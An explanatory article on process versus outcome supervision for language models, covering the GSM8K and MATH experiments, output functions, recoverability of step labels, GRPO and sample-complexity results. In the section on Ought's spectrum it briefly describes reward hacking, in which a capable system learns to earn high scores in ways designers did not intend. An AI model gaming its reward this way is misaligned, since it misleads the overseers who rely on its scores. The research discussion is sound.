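# Why the line between process and outcome depends on how the task is described

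## What process supervision and outcome supervision are

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of giving feedback to an AI system in training. Outcome supervision gives feedback on the result of the work, such as whether the answer to a sum is right, while process supervision gives feedback on the steps that led to the result. The terms became common in research on language models, which are programs that generate text piece by piece, and especially in work on mathematics, where a model writes out its reasoning line by line before answering.

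Suppose a café uses three boxes of twelve eggs a day, and a model is asked how many eggs the café uses in five days. The model might write "3 × 12 = 36 eggs a day", then "36 × 5 = 180", then "Answer: 180". A trajectory is everything the model produces on one attempt, in order, including any reasoning nobody grades. A step is a unit into which someone divides the trajectory for grading. Each line is a natural step here, but the trajectory could be divided differently. A verdict, or outcome label, is a single score for the whole of what the model submits. A step label, or process label, is a score for one step. The checker is whatever issues the verdict, which in this example is an answer key containing the number 180.

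Labels matter because training turns them into rewards, which are numbers that the training procedure is designed to maximize. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, each attempt earns a reward, and the procedure adjusts the model so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The model's policy is its rule for choosing the next step, given the problem and the steps so far. The reward can come directly from an answer key, but it often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on labelled examples to predict the label. Developers also use reward models without reinforcement learning, by having a model write many solutions and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest.

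### The definitions in symbols

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) write a trajectory as $(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$. For a language model, the state $s_h$ is the problem plus everything written so far, the action $a_h$ is the next step, and $H$ is the number of steps. Each step has a reward $r_h$. The training data contain all the rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_H$ under process supervision, but only their total, $R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h$, under outcome supervision.

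*Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) uses a different formula for the outcome reward, $R = r(s_T)$, which scores the final state alone. Its process reward is the sum $R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)$. With an answer key, $r(s_T)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The two versions of the outcome can disagree. Suppose a five-step solution has an error in its third step but still reaches the correct answer, and each sound step earns 0.2. Jia and colleagues' outcome is the total of the step rewards, 0.8, while the answer key gives 1. The total depends on the steps, though it doesn't show which one was wrong, but the answer key's score need not depend on them at all.

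Surveys of the field show the same split. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) says outcome reward models "judge only final answers". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey from the same month, says they "assess complete reasoning trajectories". The difference hardly matters in the egg example, but it will matter a good deal when the output is itself a piece of reasoning.

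Most of these definitions distinguish the two kinds of feedback by how fine-grained they are. According to *VeriGate* (2026), they "differ in granularity"; Jia and colleagues call the difference a matter of "temporal resolution". *The Critical Horizon* (2026) treats granularity as a parameter $k$, with a label on every $k$-th step. At $k = 1$, practically every step is labeled. When $k$ reaches the length of the trajectory, only the outcome label remains.

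### Two experiments on school mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes what the DeepMind researchers called the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a natural language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers.

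At the outcome end of their comparison, the researchers showed the model five worked examples and had it write its own solutions. They kept the solutions whose final number matched the answer key, regardless of the reasoning, trained the model on those, and repeated the cycle. At the process end, they trained the model to imitate the full human-written solutions in the dataset. Here the model learned from demonstrations and not from step labels, which the researchers collected separately to train a reward model. The outcome method needed one to four tokens (words or parts of words) of human-supplied text per question, while the process method needed hundreds.

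The study measured final-answer error, the share of test problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. The model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model trained on final-answer labels chose among them.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
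| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome: own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process: human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome: own solutions with right answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process: human-written solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two approaches were nearly equal in how often they produced correct answers, but they differed in the quality of their reasoning. One problem asked how many masks a character uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The outcome-trained model reached the right answer, 12, but its reasoning included the line "there are 2 days in a day", an error that grading against an answer key would miss.

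The trace error figures are noisy because annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 19.8% in the first row falls to 7.9% if both raters had to agree on a mistake, and rises to 31.7% if one rater was enough. For the 11.4% in the second row, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%. Both ends of the second range are lower, so the gap in reasoning is probably real, but the ranges overlap, so its size is uncertain. The lowest trace error in the study, 3.4%, came from imitating human solutions and then applying reinforcement learning with a reward model trained only on final-answer labels.

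OpenAI returned to the comparison in 2023 with a stronger base model, GPT-4, and harder problems from the MATH dataset. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had people mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first incorrect one. They gathered 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They used this feedback only to train the reward models, and kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed rather than training it with reinforcement learning.

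For each of 500 test problems, the solver wrote 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. An automatic check then compared the chosen solution's final answer with the answer key. Even though the check covered only final answers, the reward model trained on step labels did best, picking a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The one trained on final answers did so for 72.4%, and a majority vote gave the correct answer for 69.6%.

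Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their headline comparison differed in more than the type of supervision. The outcome-trained model had about ten times as much data, while the people labelling steps saw a selection weighted towards convincing wrong solutions, which were chosen as the most informative. A smaller experiment removed these differences by using the same sets of solutions for every form of supervision, with the large step-trained reward model standing in for the human labellers. Process supervision again performed better. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI presented the result as good news for safety as well, because the method that rewards reasoning people endorse had also performed better. The company added that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

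Both experiments are now dated. In late 2022, the best reported error rate on grade-school word problems was 12.7%. Models have since advanced far beyond both GSM8K and MATH, and by April 2026 *QED-Nano* (2026) had described how to teach a very small model to prove hard theorems.

### A spectrum with two ideas in it

Some months before the DeepMind study, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, an organisation then building an AI research assistant, had applied the same contrast to whole machine-learning systems, which they arranged along a spectrum with process at one end and outcome at the other. A process-based system breaks a task into parts that people can understand, and its developers supervise the reasoning steps directly. In outcome-based systems, training tunes everything at once to improve the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun preferred the process end because the results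 of long-range forecasts and policy decisions arrive too late to train on, and because a capable system that learns from a measure of results may learn to earn a high score in a way the designer did not want, which the field calls reward hacking.

One of Stuhlmüller and Byun's examples is an AI adviser on business decisions. At the outcome end, developers train a network on trades, product launches and hiring, and reward it for decisions that turn out to raise returns. At the process end, the system imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to assess them thoroughly. An in-between version imitates the human's choices but uses predicted long-term figures to choose among options that look equally good beforehand. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most real systems to fall between the two ends.

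In this example, process and outcome judgements can both apply to the same unit, such as one decision to hire one person. They differ only in whether the judge waits to see how the decision turned out. "Process versus outcome" therefore covers both how finely the work is labelled and whether the label comes from inspecting the work or from its consequences.

Step labels can be made entirely from information about results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common way of doing this without human graders. A model takes the solution up to step $t$ and continues it $N$ times, and the label for step $t$ is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer. If six of eight reach it, the step scores 0.75. These labels are as fine-grained as human step labels. Uesato and colleagues used a cruder method for their outcome-trained reward model, giving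 every step in a solution the same label according to whether the final answer was right. The reward model's predictions still agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that checking steps was easier for the model than working out the answer, and warned that this might be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

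Even the human labels in that study depended on both a step's content and where it led. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that contained incorrect information, or one that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

A coarse label can likewise come from inspecting the steps. In their smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues also had the step-trained reward model give each solution a single verdict, and trained other reward models on those verdicts. This worked noticeably better than using verdicts from an answer key, because an answer key passes solutions that are right by luck. They found it unclear which set of verdicts should count as outcome supervision, leaned towards those from the step-trained model, and invited readers to decide. Others have since tried to separate the two ideas deliberately. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards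 for single steps and also advises against basing those rewards on information about outcomes.

### When the task is to write a proof

In the egg problem, the result and the reasoning are easy to tell apart. The output function, which selects the part of the trajectory the grader sees, returns only "180". But if the task is to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, the last line of any proof simply repeats the claim given in the task, so checking that line is useless. The user asked for the argument, which consists of steps.

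Grading a proof can count as either process or outcome supervision. *QED-Nano* instructs its grader to look for logical errors and incorrect steps, to give credit for an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it, and then to give one score between 0 and 7. This is outcome supervision if we classify by how finely the feedback is divided, since a single number covers the whole proof, but it looks like process supervision if we classify by what the grader examines, which is all reasoning. The same problem arises with a proof that a computer checks line by line. It also arises, in a different way, with a program, which is a set of steps that someone may judge purely by running it.

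Part of the difficulty is that there are two separate questions. One is whether the step labels are recoverable from the artifact, which is the text being graded. In the case of a proof, they are recoverable if someone who has the proof can label every step. The other is whether the verdict fixes the labels. A score of 5 out of 7 fixes them only if someone who knows just the score could work them out without looking at the proof.

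## The part of the work that is graded

Whether step labels can be recovered depends on how much of the trajectory the grader receives. The output function $f$ takes a trajectory $\tau$ and returns the graded artifact $f(\tau)$, which is "180" in the egg problem.

### One fraction, three responses

Suppose the task is to simplify 16/64, and a model gives three responses:

- Response A halves the top and bottom repeatedly: 16/64 = 8/32 = 4/16 = 2/8 = 1/4.
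- Response B crosses out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4.
- Response C halves once to get 8/32, then slips, taking 8 to go into 32 three times, and answers 1/3.

B is right by luck. Crossing out matching digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction, and would turn 16/61 into 1. It happens to work for 16/64 and a few other fractions, such as 19/95.

The step labels in this example record step validity, meaning whether a step follows from what comes before it, regardless of whether it helps reach the goal.

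| Response | Step labels | Verdict if $f$ keeps the answer | Verdict if $f$ keeps the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | valid, valid, valid, valid | pass | pass |
| B | invalid | pass | fail |
| C | valid, invalid | fail | fail |

When $f$ keeps only the answer, A and B have the same artifact, "1/4". Even a perfect checker can't pass one and fail the other, because it receives the same input both times.

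If the task is instead to "show that 16/64 = 1/4", the model has to submit its working, as with the proof about the square root of 2, so $f$ keeps the text. A passes and B fails. The model may have written exactly the same words as before, but the output function has changed with the request. $f$ still keeps only the text the model submits. If the model crossed out the sixes in ungraded notes and then submitted four halvings, its submission would be identical to A's.

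### A test for recoverability

Write $\ell(\tau)$ for the list of step labels that belongs to trajectory $\tau$. The labels are recoverable from the artifact if some function $g$ turns artifacts into labels, so that $\ell(\tau) = g(f(\tau))$ for every trajectory. Such a $g$ exists exactly when any two trajectories with the same artifact have the same step labels. The proof takes two lines:

1. If $g$ exists and $f(\tau) = f(\tau')$, then $\ell(\tau) = g(f(\tau)) = g(f(\tau')) = \ell(\tau')$.
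2. Conversely, if trajectories with the same artifact always have the same labels, let $g(a)$ be the labels common to all trajectories whose artifact is $a$; then $\ell(\tau) = g(f(\tau))$.

One pair of trajectories is enough to show that labels cannot be recovered. A and B are such a pair when $f$ keeps the answer.

Philosophers call the relation in this test supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if two things can't differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco painting molecule for molecule. The copy must share the original's arrangement of colours, which supervenes on the molecules, but authorship does not supervene on them, since El Greco painted only one of the two. Similarly, the validity of the steps does not supervene on the answer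 "1/4".

Asking for the working doesn't always make the labels recoverable. Suppose $f$ keeps the equations in a response but drops the words. Response B becomes "16/64 = 1/4", and so does a response that validly divides the top and bottom by 16. The grader could now distinguish A from B, but not B from the valid response. The equation is true in both cases, and B's error is in its reason for writing the equation, which $f$ has dropped.

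Keeping more of the trajectory never makes labels harder to recover. If $f'$ keeps at least as much as $f$, then some function $h$ extracts the smaller artifact from the larger one, so $f(\tau) = h(f'(\tau))$. Anyone who can get the labels from $f(\tau)$ can also get them from $f'(\tau)$ by applying $h$ first.

The test also depends on which trajectories are compared. The encyclopedia entry notes a similar ambiguity in the definition of supervenience, where "cannot" may mean that a difference is logically impossible or only that the laws of nature rule it out. For a language model, the comparison could cover everything a model might conceivably write or only what one particular model does write. If a model never crosses out digits and reaches 1/4 only by sound steps, then the answer 1/4 is a reliable sign that its steps were valid. But training changes the model, and an answer key does not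 penalize crossing out digits when the answer is correct. Labels that could be recovered from the answers at the start of training may no longer be recoverable by the end.

### When the grader receives everything

At one extreme, $f$ keeps the entire trajectory. Two trajectories with the same artifact are then the same trajectory, so they have the same labels and the test can't fail. Any label someone could work out from the trajectory is a label on the artifact, so every process label counts as an outcome label.

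In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, a reward depends only on the current state and action. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, point out that many real rewards depend on what happened earlier. Their example is a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. If the robot's state has no record of past requests, it may learn to make coffee all the time or never. Adding a variable that records whether an order is outstanding makes the reward depend only on the current state and action again. Gaon and Brafman say that a fix of this kind is always possible "except for pathological cases".

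The fraction works the same way. If the state is only the fraction the model has reached so far, A and B both end in 1/4, so a reward that goes to A and not to B has to depend on the history. Suppose the state also includes a marker that starts at "clean" and changes permanently to "spoiled" at the first invalid step. Then A ends in (1/4, clean) and B in (1/4, spoiled), and a reward on the final state alone can go to A and not to B.

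With language models, nobody needs to add anything, because the state usually includes the whole history already, as it does in Jia and colleagues' notation. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same kind of state and writes the reward as

$$R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} r(s_{t+1}) & \text{if } s_{t+1} \text{ is terminal,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This looks like pure outcome supervision, since the only reward comes at the end and depends on the final state. But the final state is the full text. Suppose a grader scores each of $T$ steps, giving $r(s_t, a_t)$ to step $t$. Every earlier state is an opening stretch of the final text, $s_{\text{end}}$, so the grader can wait until the end, reread the text and award the total in one go:

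$$\tilde{r}(s_{\text{end}}) = r(s_1, a_1) + r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots + r(s_T, a_T).$$

Each trajectory gets the same total reward as before, so the same policies score best. But the learner can no longer tell which steps contributed to the reward, because it all arrives at the end. Still, the formula for an outcome reward, $r$ applied to the final state, describes a grader who checks every line just as well as one who uses an answer key.

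Storing the history naively can lead to complexity that grows exponentially with its length. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives the order as $(|\mathcal{S}| + |\mathcal{A}|)^H$ for a history of length $H$ with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions. A short summary of the history often works instead. In that paper, one extra number per objective was enough to combine several objectives that discount the future differently.

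Gaon and Brafman had their agents learn the summary from experience. An agent stores the sequences of states and actions that earned a reward and those that did not. A separate procedure then searches for a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, that accepts the rewarded sequences and rejects the others. The automaton's current state becomes part of the agent's state. For the fraction, an automaton with two states, clean and spoiled, could track validity.

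The history of a written response is easy to keep, since the text is already there, but it is harder to judge. *The Critical Horizon* points out that a model's output may be "fully readable" while the labels are still missing, because deciding whether each step is valid can take human experts or formal verification. The test depends only on whether the function $g$ exists, not on whether anyone knows what $g$ is or has the resources to apply it.

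### When the whole response is one step

The line between process and outcome depends partly on how finely someone divides the trajectory. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, define a process reward model as a function that takes a trajectory and returns a sequence of pairs, each a segment of the text and its reward. The definition doesn't fix the number of segments, so a model that gives one reward to the whole response satisfies it. Sullivan and Koller therefore call an outcome reward model a "trivial" process reward model. They add that the division into steps depends on the reward model. Some systems ask the language model to number its steps, while others cut the text where the model was most uncertain about the next token.

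The same thing happens with whole systems. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) discusses the researcher Eric Drexler's vision of many specialised AI services in place of one general agent. Each service has a clear role in the larger system, but its own training rewards results. A check on what one service delivers is an outcome label for that service's developers, but a label on one step for someone supervising the larger system.

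Sullivan and Koller's main result is a proof that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, has the same objective as a method with step rewards, though it appears very different from process supervision. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. The method compares the verdict on each attempt with the group's average and gives every token in the attempt equal credit or blame. The proof assumes a common way of averaging over tokens and one update per batch. In the equivalent version, a step is a stretch of text that several attempts share, and its reward is the average verdict on those attempts. Text that appears in only one attempt gets that attempt's verdict.

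This can be applied to the three responses, with an answer key as the checker. A and B score 1 and C scores 0, for an average of 2/3. If A and C are identical through 8/32 and B differs from the first word, the shared opening gets the average of A's and C's scores, which is 1/2. This is below the group's average, so the update pushes the model away from the valid halving. The crossed-out sixes in B get 1, which is above average, so the update pushes the model towards them. These are step rewards, but they contain no information about validity because they come entirely from final answers.

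### Is the distinction empty?

If the output function $f$ keeps everything, every process label is an outcome label, and if the whole response is one step, every outcome label is a process label. Whoever describes a training method can choose both $f$ and the size of the steps, so one could object that any method can be given either name and that the names tell us nothing about the method.

The objection is right that calling a method "outcome supervision" tells us little until we know what counts as the outcome. But a distinction can be relative and still be meaningful. Whether Lyon is abroad depends on where the speaker lives, and for someone who lives in Leeds, it is. Similarly, the validity labels are not recoverable if $f$ keeps only the answer to the fraction problem, as A and B prove, but the validity of the written steps is recoverable if $f$ keeps the full text. Recoverability depends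 on $f$ and the labels, not on what the method is called.

In an actual training run, $f$ depends on what the checker uses, not on how someone describes the task. An answer key that receives only "1/4" will still pass response B, even if a developer says that "the outcome" includes the way B reached 1/4. A paper's notation may not show what $f$ is either. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) writes the reward as $R(x, y)$, a function of the prompt $x$ and the complete response $y$. That notation fits both an answer key that checks only the last number and a mathematician who reads every line.

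Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its outcome is the best available. Critics object that breaking a promise, for example, can be wrong even when it produces more happiness. A consequentialist can reply that the broken promise is itself a bad part of the outcome. Philosophers call this move "consequentializing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentializing*, the standard view is now that an act's outcome is everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, including the act itself. This is the ethical counterpart of an $f$ that keeps everything. Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible theory can take this form. James Dreier went further and concluded that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is empty, because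 the two versions of a theory differ only as the same temperature does in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some moral views cannot be recast as consequentialist, however much the outcome includes. Brown counts a theory as consequentialist if there is a single ranking of possible worlds, the same for every person and situation, whose top-ranked options are always the right ones. A theory of rights can break this condition by forbidding people to violate a right even to prevent someone else from violating two. Given a choice between a world in which only Ann violates a right and a world in which only Ben does, Ann must choose the second and Ben must choose the first, and no single ranking can put each world above the other. A theory with absolute prohibitions can also break the condition, because it may hold that everything a person can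 do is wrong, whereas a complete ranking of finitely many options always has a top.

Brown's other main example is a "satisficing" theory, which accepts any option that provides at least 80% as much well-being as the best one. An option worth 80 is wrong when the alternatives are worth 100 and 120, but permissible when they are worth 100 and 60. Because the option worth 100 is permissible both times, the first case requires a ranking that puts it above the option worth 80, and the second requires one that doesn't.

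Many defenders of consequentializing reply by letting the ranking vary from person to person. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe should prefer that he keep his promise and two other people break theirs, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises. Brown answers that this gives each person a different thing to maximize, whereas the original idea was that everyone should maximize one thing, the good. Dreier sees no need to accommodate theories on which every option can be wrong, because he finds them implausible. Much of this disagreement is about how strict the definition of consequentialism should be. But Brown's argument shows that a very broad notion of an outcome doesn't make the theory trivial, provided that the ranking still has to meet some conditions.

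In GRPO, the implied reward for A's first halving depends on how other attempts turned out, just as the satisficer's judgement of one option depends on which other options are available. The reward was 1/2 because C made a mistake later on. If C had continued correctly, it would have been 1, even with A unchanged. That reward can't be recovered from response A, even when $f$ keeps all of it. Keeping everything makes a process label into an outcome label only if the label depends on the trajectory alone. Validity labels meet this condition, since crossing out the sixes is a mistake whatever happens in other attempts.

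## What one verdict says about each step

A grader may read every line of a proof and then report only a pass or a fail. The step labels can be recovered from the text, but the training procedure receives a single number. How much that number tells us about each step depends on how the grader turns the steps into a verdict.

### The product rule

Let $v_i$ be 1 if step $i$ is valid and 0 if it isn't. Let $c$, the completeness term, be 1 if the last step reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. For a proof of $n$ steps, a strict grader's verdict is

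$$V = v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_n \times c.$$

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. *The Critical Horizon* uses the same formula without $c$. Lightman and colleagues use it in their step-trained reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution.

The completeness term is there because a solution can stop short of the goal even when all its steps are valid. The working "16/64 = 8/32 = 4/16" contains no errors, but it doesn't show that 16/64 = 1/4. Similarly, an AI agent operating a computer for a user might find the right product but meet a login wall before it can fill the cart. The scoring scheme in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives that agent full marks for its steps and a fail for the outcome.

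A pass gives far more information about the steps than a fail does. If $V = 1$, every factor is 1, so every step is valid. If $V = 0$, we know only that at least one factor is 0. Eight steps can be labeled valid or invalid in $2^8 = 256$ ways, and a pass leaves only the one in which all the steps are valid. A fail leaves the other 255, as well as the all-valid one if the proof may have stopped short.

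Lightman and colleagues relied on this asymmetry when they designed their comparison. Outcome and process supervision give the same information about a correct solution. When a solution is incorrect, step labels that stop at the first mistake add only the location of that mistake. Labeling the later steps as well would have given process supervision a larger advantage.

### What the first error adds

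Information theory can measure the information in that location. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose, ignoring completeness, that each proof has eight steps, that half of the proofs are valid, and that the first error in an invalid proof is equally likely to fall on any step. The verdict then carries 1 bit.

Now suppose the grader reports where the first error is, or that there is none. When a proof fails, the report identifies one of eight equally likely positions, which gives $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Half of the proofs fail, so the report carries $1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.5$ bits on average.

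If a proportion $p$ of proofs is valid, the verdict carries $b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits, and the report carries $b(p) + (1-p)\log_2 n$. The difference shrinks as more proofs are valid, because a valid proof has no error to locate. For eight steps, the figures in bits are:

| Share of proofs that are valid | Verdict | First error, or its absence | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
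| 10% | 0.47 | 3.17 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The difference also grows with the number of steps, though slowly. When half of all proofs are valid, each doubling adds half a bit, so the difference is 3 bits at 64 steps.

In practice, longer proofs also fail more often, which widens the gap. *The Critical Horizon* gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99% of the time. All 100 steps are correct in only about 37% of attempts. If the errors are independent, the position of the first error carries about 5.1 bits of information, while the verdict carries about 0.95 bits.

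In that example, an average of 99 out of 100 steps are correct, but only 37% of proofs are correct throughout. A training method that adds up step scores will therefore give a nearly perfect score to a model whose proofs usually fail. *The Critical Horizon* recommends starting with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and moving towards the product as the model improves.

The labelling rule determines whether the first error settles all the later labels. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check solutions to hard mathematics problems, counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error. Under that rule, if every step uses the one before it, every step after the first error is incorrect, and the step labels contain only 2.5 bits. If the grader asks only whether each step follows from the previous ones, later steps can still be valid, and the labels contain more than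 2.5 bits.

### When the product rule fails

The rule assumes that graders can judge each step on its own, that errors never cancel out, that graders excuse no errors, and that every fault lies in a written step. A counterexample to each assumption is easy to construct.

Suppose a proof derives Lemma A from Lemma B, and later derives Lemma B from Lemma A. Each derivation may be flawless, and a grader who checked them separately would then mark both valid, but the proof should fail because it establishes neither lemma. Allowing a step to rely only on earlier lines prevents this circularity, but it doesn't help with a line such as "choose N larger than a bound K that we will fix below". That line is sound only if K doesn't depend on N, so the grader has to read on before labelling it.

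Two errors cancel in the working "16/64 = 16/32 = 8/32 = 1/4". The first step halves only the bottom, which doubles the fraction, and the second halves only the top, which brings the fraction back to its original value. Both of these steps are invalid, but a checker that compares the first fraction with the last will pass the work. A strict reader of every line would reject it, so this failure occurs mainly in checkers that look at the final result.

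Some graders deliberately accept solutions that contain errors. The grading prompt in *OPV* (2025) instructs the grading model to count a step as correct if a later step accurately revises it, and to accept a whole solution if its conclusions are right and at least one approach is sound. A solution that finds two roots of an equation and later discards one that doesn't fit would pass. This seems sensible for reasoning that includes corrections, but it means that a solution can pass even if some steps were invalid when they were written.

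Omissions are harder to assign to a step. Consider an argument by induction that every whole number equals the next one. If $n = n + 1$, then adding 1 to both sides gives $n + 1 = n + 2$, so whenever the claim holds for one number, it holds for the next. That step is valid, but the argument lacks a first number for which the claim is true. A grader can keep the product rule by marking the conclusion invalid, since it doesn't follow from the earlier lines. But the conclusion doesn't need rewriting, because the repair would be to add a line somewhere else. Programs often raise this problem, since they can fail because they lack a check that no existing line was meant to perform.

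When errors cancel or the grader forgives them, a pass doesn't guarantee that every step is valid. Circular lemmas or omissions can also make a solution fail even if every step is valid when judged alone.

### Learning from many verdicts

The calculation in bits concerns one proof. A single verdict can leave the step labels open, but a learner sees thousands of proofs and can learn from comparing their verdicts. Suppose one complete proof consists of steps P and Q and passes, while another consists of P and R and fails. Then R is the invalid step, although neither verdict is enough to show it alone. Total scores can also reveal what each step is worth. If steps $a$ and $b$ earn 3 points together, $a$ and $c$ earn 4, and $b$ and $c$ earn 5, then $a$, $b$ and $c$ must be worth 1, 2 and 3 points.

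Jia and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. The learner has a fixed set of $N$ trajectories, each with only its total reward. It searches a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards on fresh trajectories, and hands the result to any algorithm designed for process supervision. With high probability, the fitted function's estimate of a policy's average reward is off by at most roughly

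$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy. For a given accuracy, the data needed grow with the cube of the number of steps. That is a real cost, but it is polynomial, whereas people had feared exponential growth. Standard algorithms with access to step rewards also need data in proportion to $C$, so the paper concludes that outcome supervision is no harder statistically, up to polynomial factors in $H$.

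Much depends on $C$, the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often that choice appears in the data. Suppose each trajectory in the data consists of 20 random choices between left and right, and the new policy always goes left. A sequence of 20 lefts appears about once in a million trajectories, but a left at any particular step appears in half of them. If the state records only the step number, $C$ is 2. Earlier analyses would have used the ratio for whole trajectories, which is about a million.

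The smaller ratio is enough, which is surprising because a fitted reward function could set rewards too high early in a trajectory and too low later, and still match the totals. The proof deals with this by considering trajectories that pass through the same state. These combine different openings with different endings, so the endings could not all cancel an error that varied with the opening.

The theorem requires the outcome to be a sum of step rewards, but a strict verdict on a proof is a product of the steps' validity labels. The product can be turned into a sum by adding a marker to the state that records whether any step so far was invalid, and giving the whole reward at the end. But then process supervision also gives zero reward at every earlier step, so the comparison no longer involves validity labels.

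The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is in the class $\mathcal{R}$ and that the data cover the policies of interest. Coverage is a serious problem for language models when each token is an action, because the state contains the whole text so far and two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then essentially becomes the ratio for whole trajectories, which can grow exponentially with length.

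In the same paper, Jia and colleagues examined step labels made from rollouts, which are repeated continuations from a given step. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of solving a problem. In one attempt, its chance after each of three steps is 0.9, 0.9 and 0, so it fails. In another, it is 0.3, 0.4 and 1, so it succeeds. Adding up the chances gives 1.8 for the failure and 1.7 for the success. Adding up the changes at each step gives −0.5 and +0.5, which ranks the attempts correctly because the intermediate values cancel. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding changes of this kind, called advantages, preserves the best policy, while rewarding the chances themselves can lead to a policy that falls short by at least a third of the maximum total reward.

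### Where seeing the steps saves data

Jia and colleagues left open what happens when the learner gathers its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found that total rewards are again almost as good as step rewards if some set of data could cover all the relevant policies. The learner has to be more careful, though, because it can get stuck if it fits the rewards first and plans afterwards.

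In their example, the first step is worth 0.20, and the second is worth 0.20 for the better action and 0.19 for the worse one. A wrong reward function values the first step at 0 and the second at 0.38 for the better action and 0.39 for the worse one. A learner that adopts this function ranks the worse action higher and keeps taking it. Both functions predict a total of 0.39 for that action, so the learner never collects the observation that would correct the mistake. Observing the first step's reward once would reveal the error. Their algorithm avoids this problem by fitting rewards and long-term values together.

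Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step task in which outcome supervision needs exponentially more data. The learner has to find a hidden direction in a space of $d$ dimensions. Let $w$ measure how close its guess is. The two rewards are

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 + w + \text{bonus}), \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - w),$$

and among the available guesses only the exact one earns the bonus. With step rewards, the task resembles the children's game of hot and cold, since every guess provides some information about the hidden direction. In the total, $w$ cancels, so every wrong guess earns the same amount on average. The data needed grow roughly with $d^2$ in the first case and exponentially with $d$ in the second. At $d = 100$, the construction allows more than 600 million directions, and a learner who sees only totals has little choice but to keep trying them.

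This is compatible with the positive results, because no modest dataset covers hundreds of millions of options. The learner with step rewards succeeds by using the simple formula for $r_2$, which the total hides. Such exact cancellation may be rare in real proofs, but the example shows that totals are not always as good as step rewards.

The product rule can also make it hard to judge an early step from verdicts on completed attempts alone. Suppose the first step of a long proof is followed by 100 more, each correct 90% of the time. If the first step is invalid, no attempt passes. If it is valid, only about one attempt in 37,000 passes, so even a long run of failures is weak evidence that the step is invalid. If each later step is correct 99% of the time, more than one in three attempts passes, and a handful of attempts is usually enough to tell whether the first step is valid.

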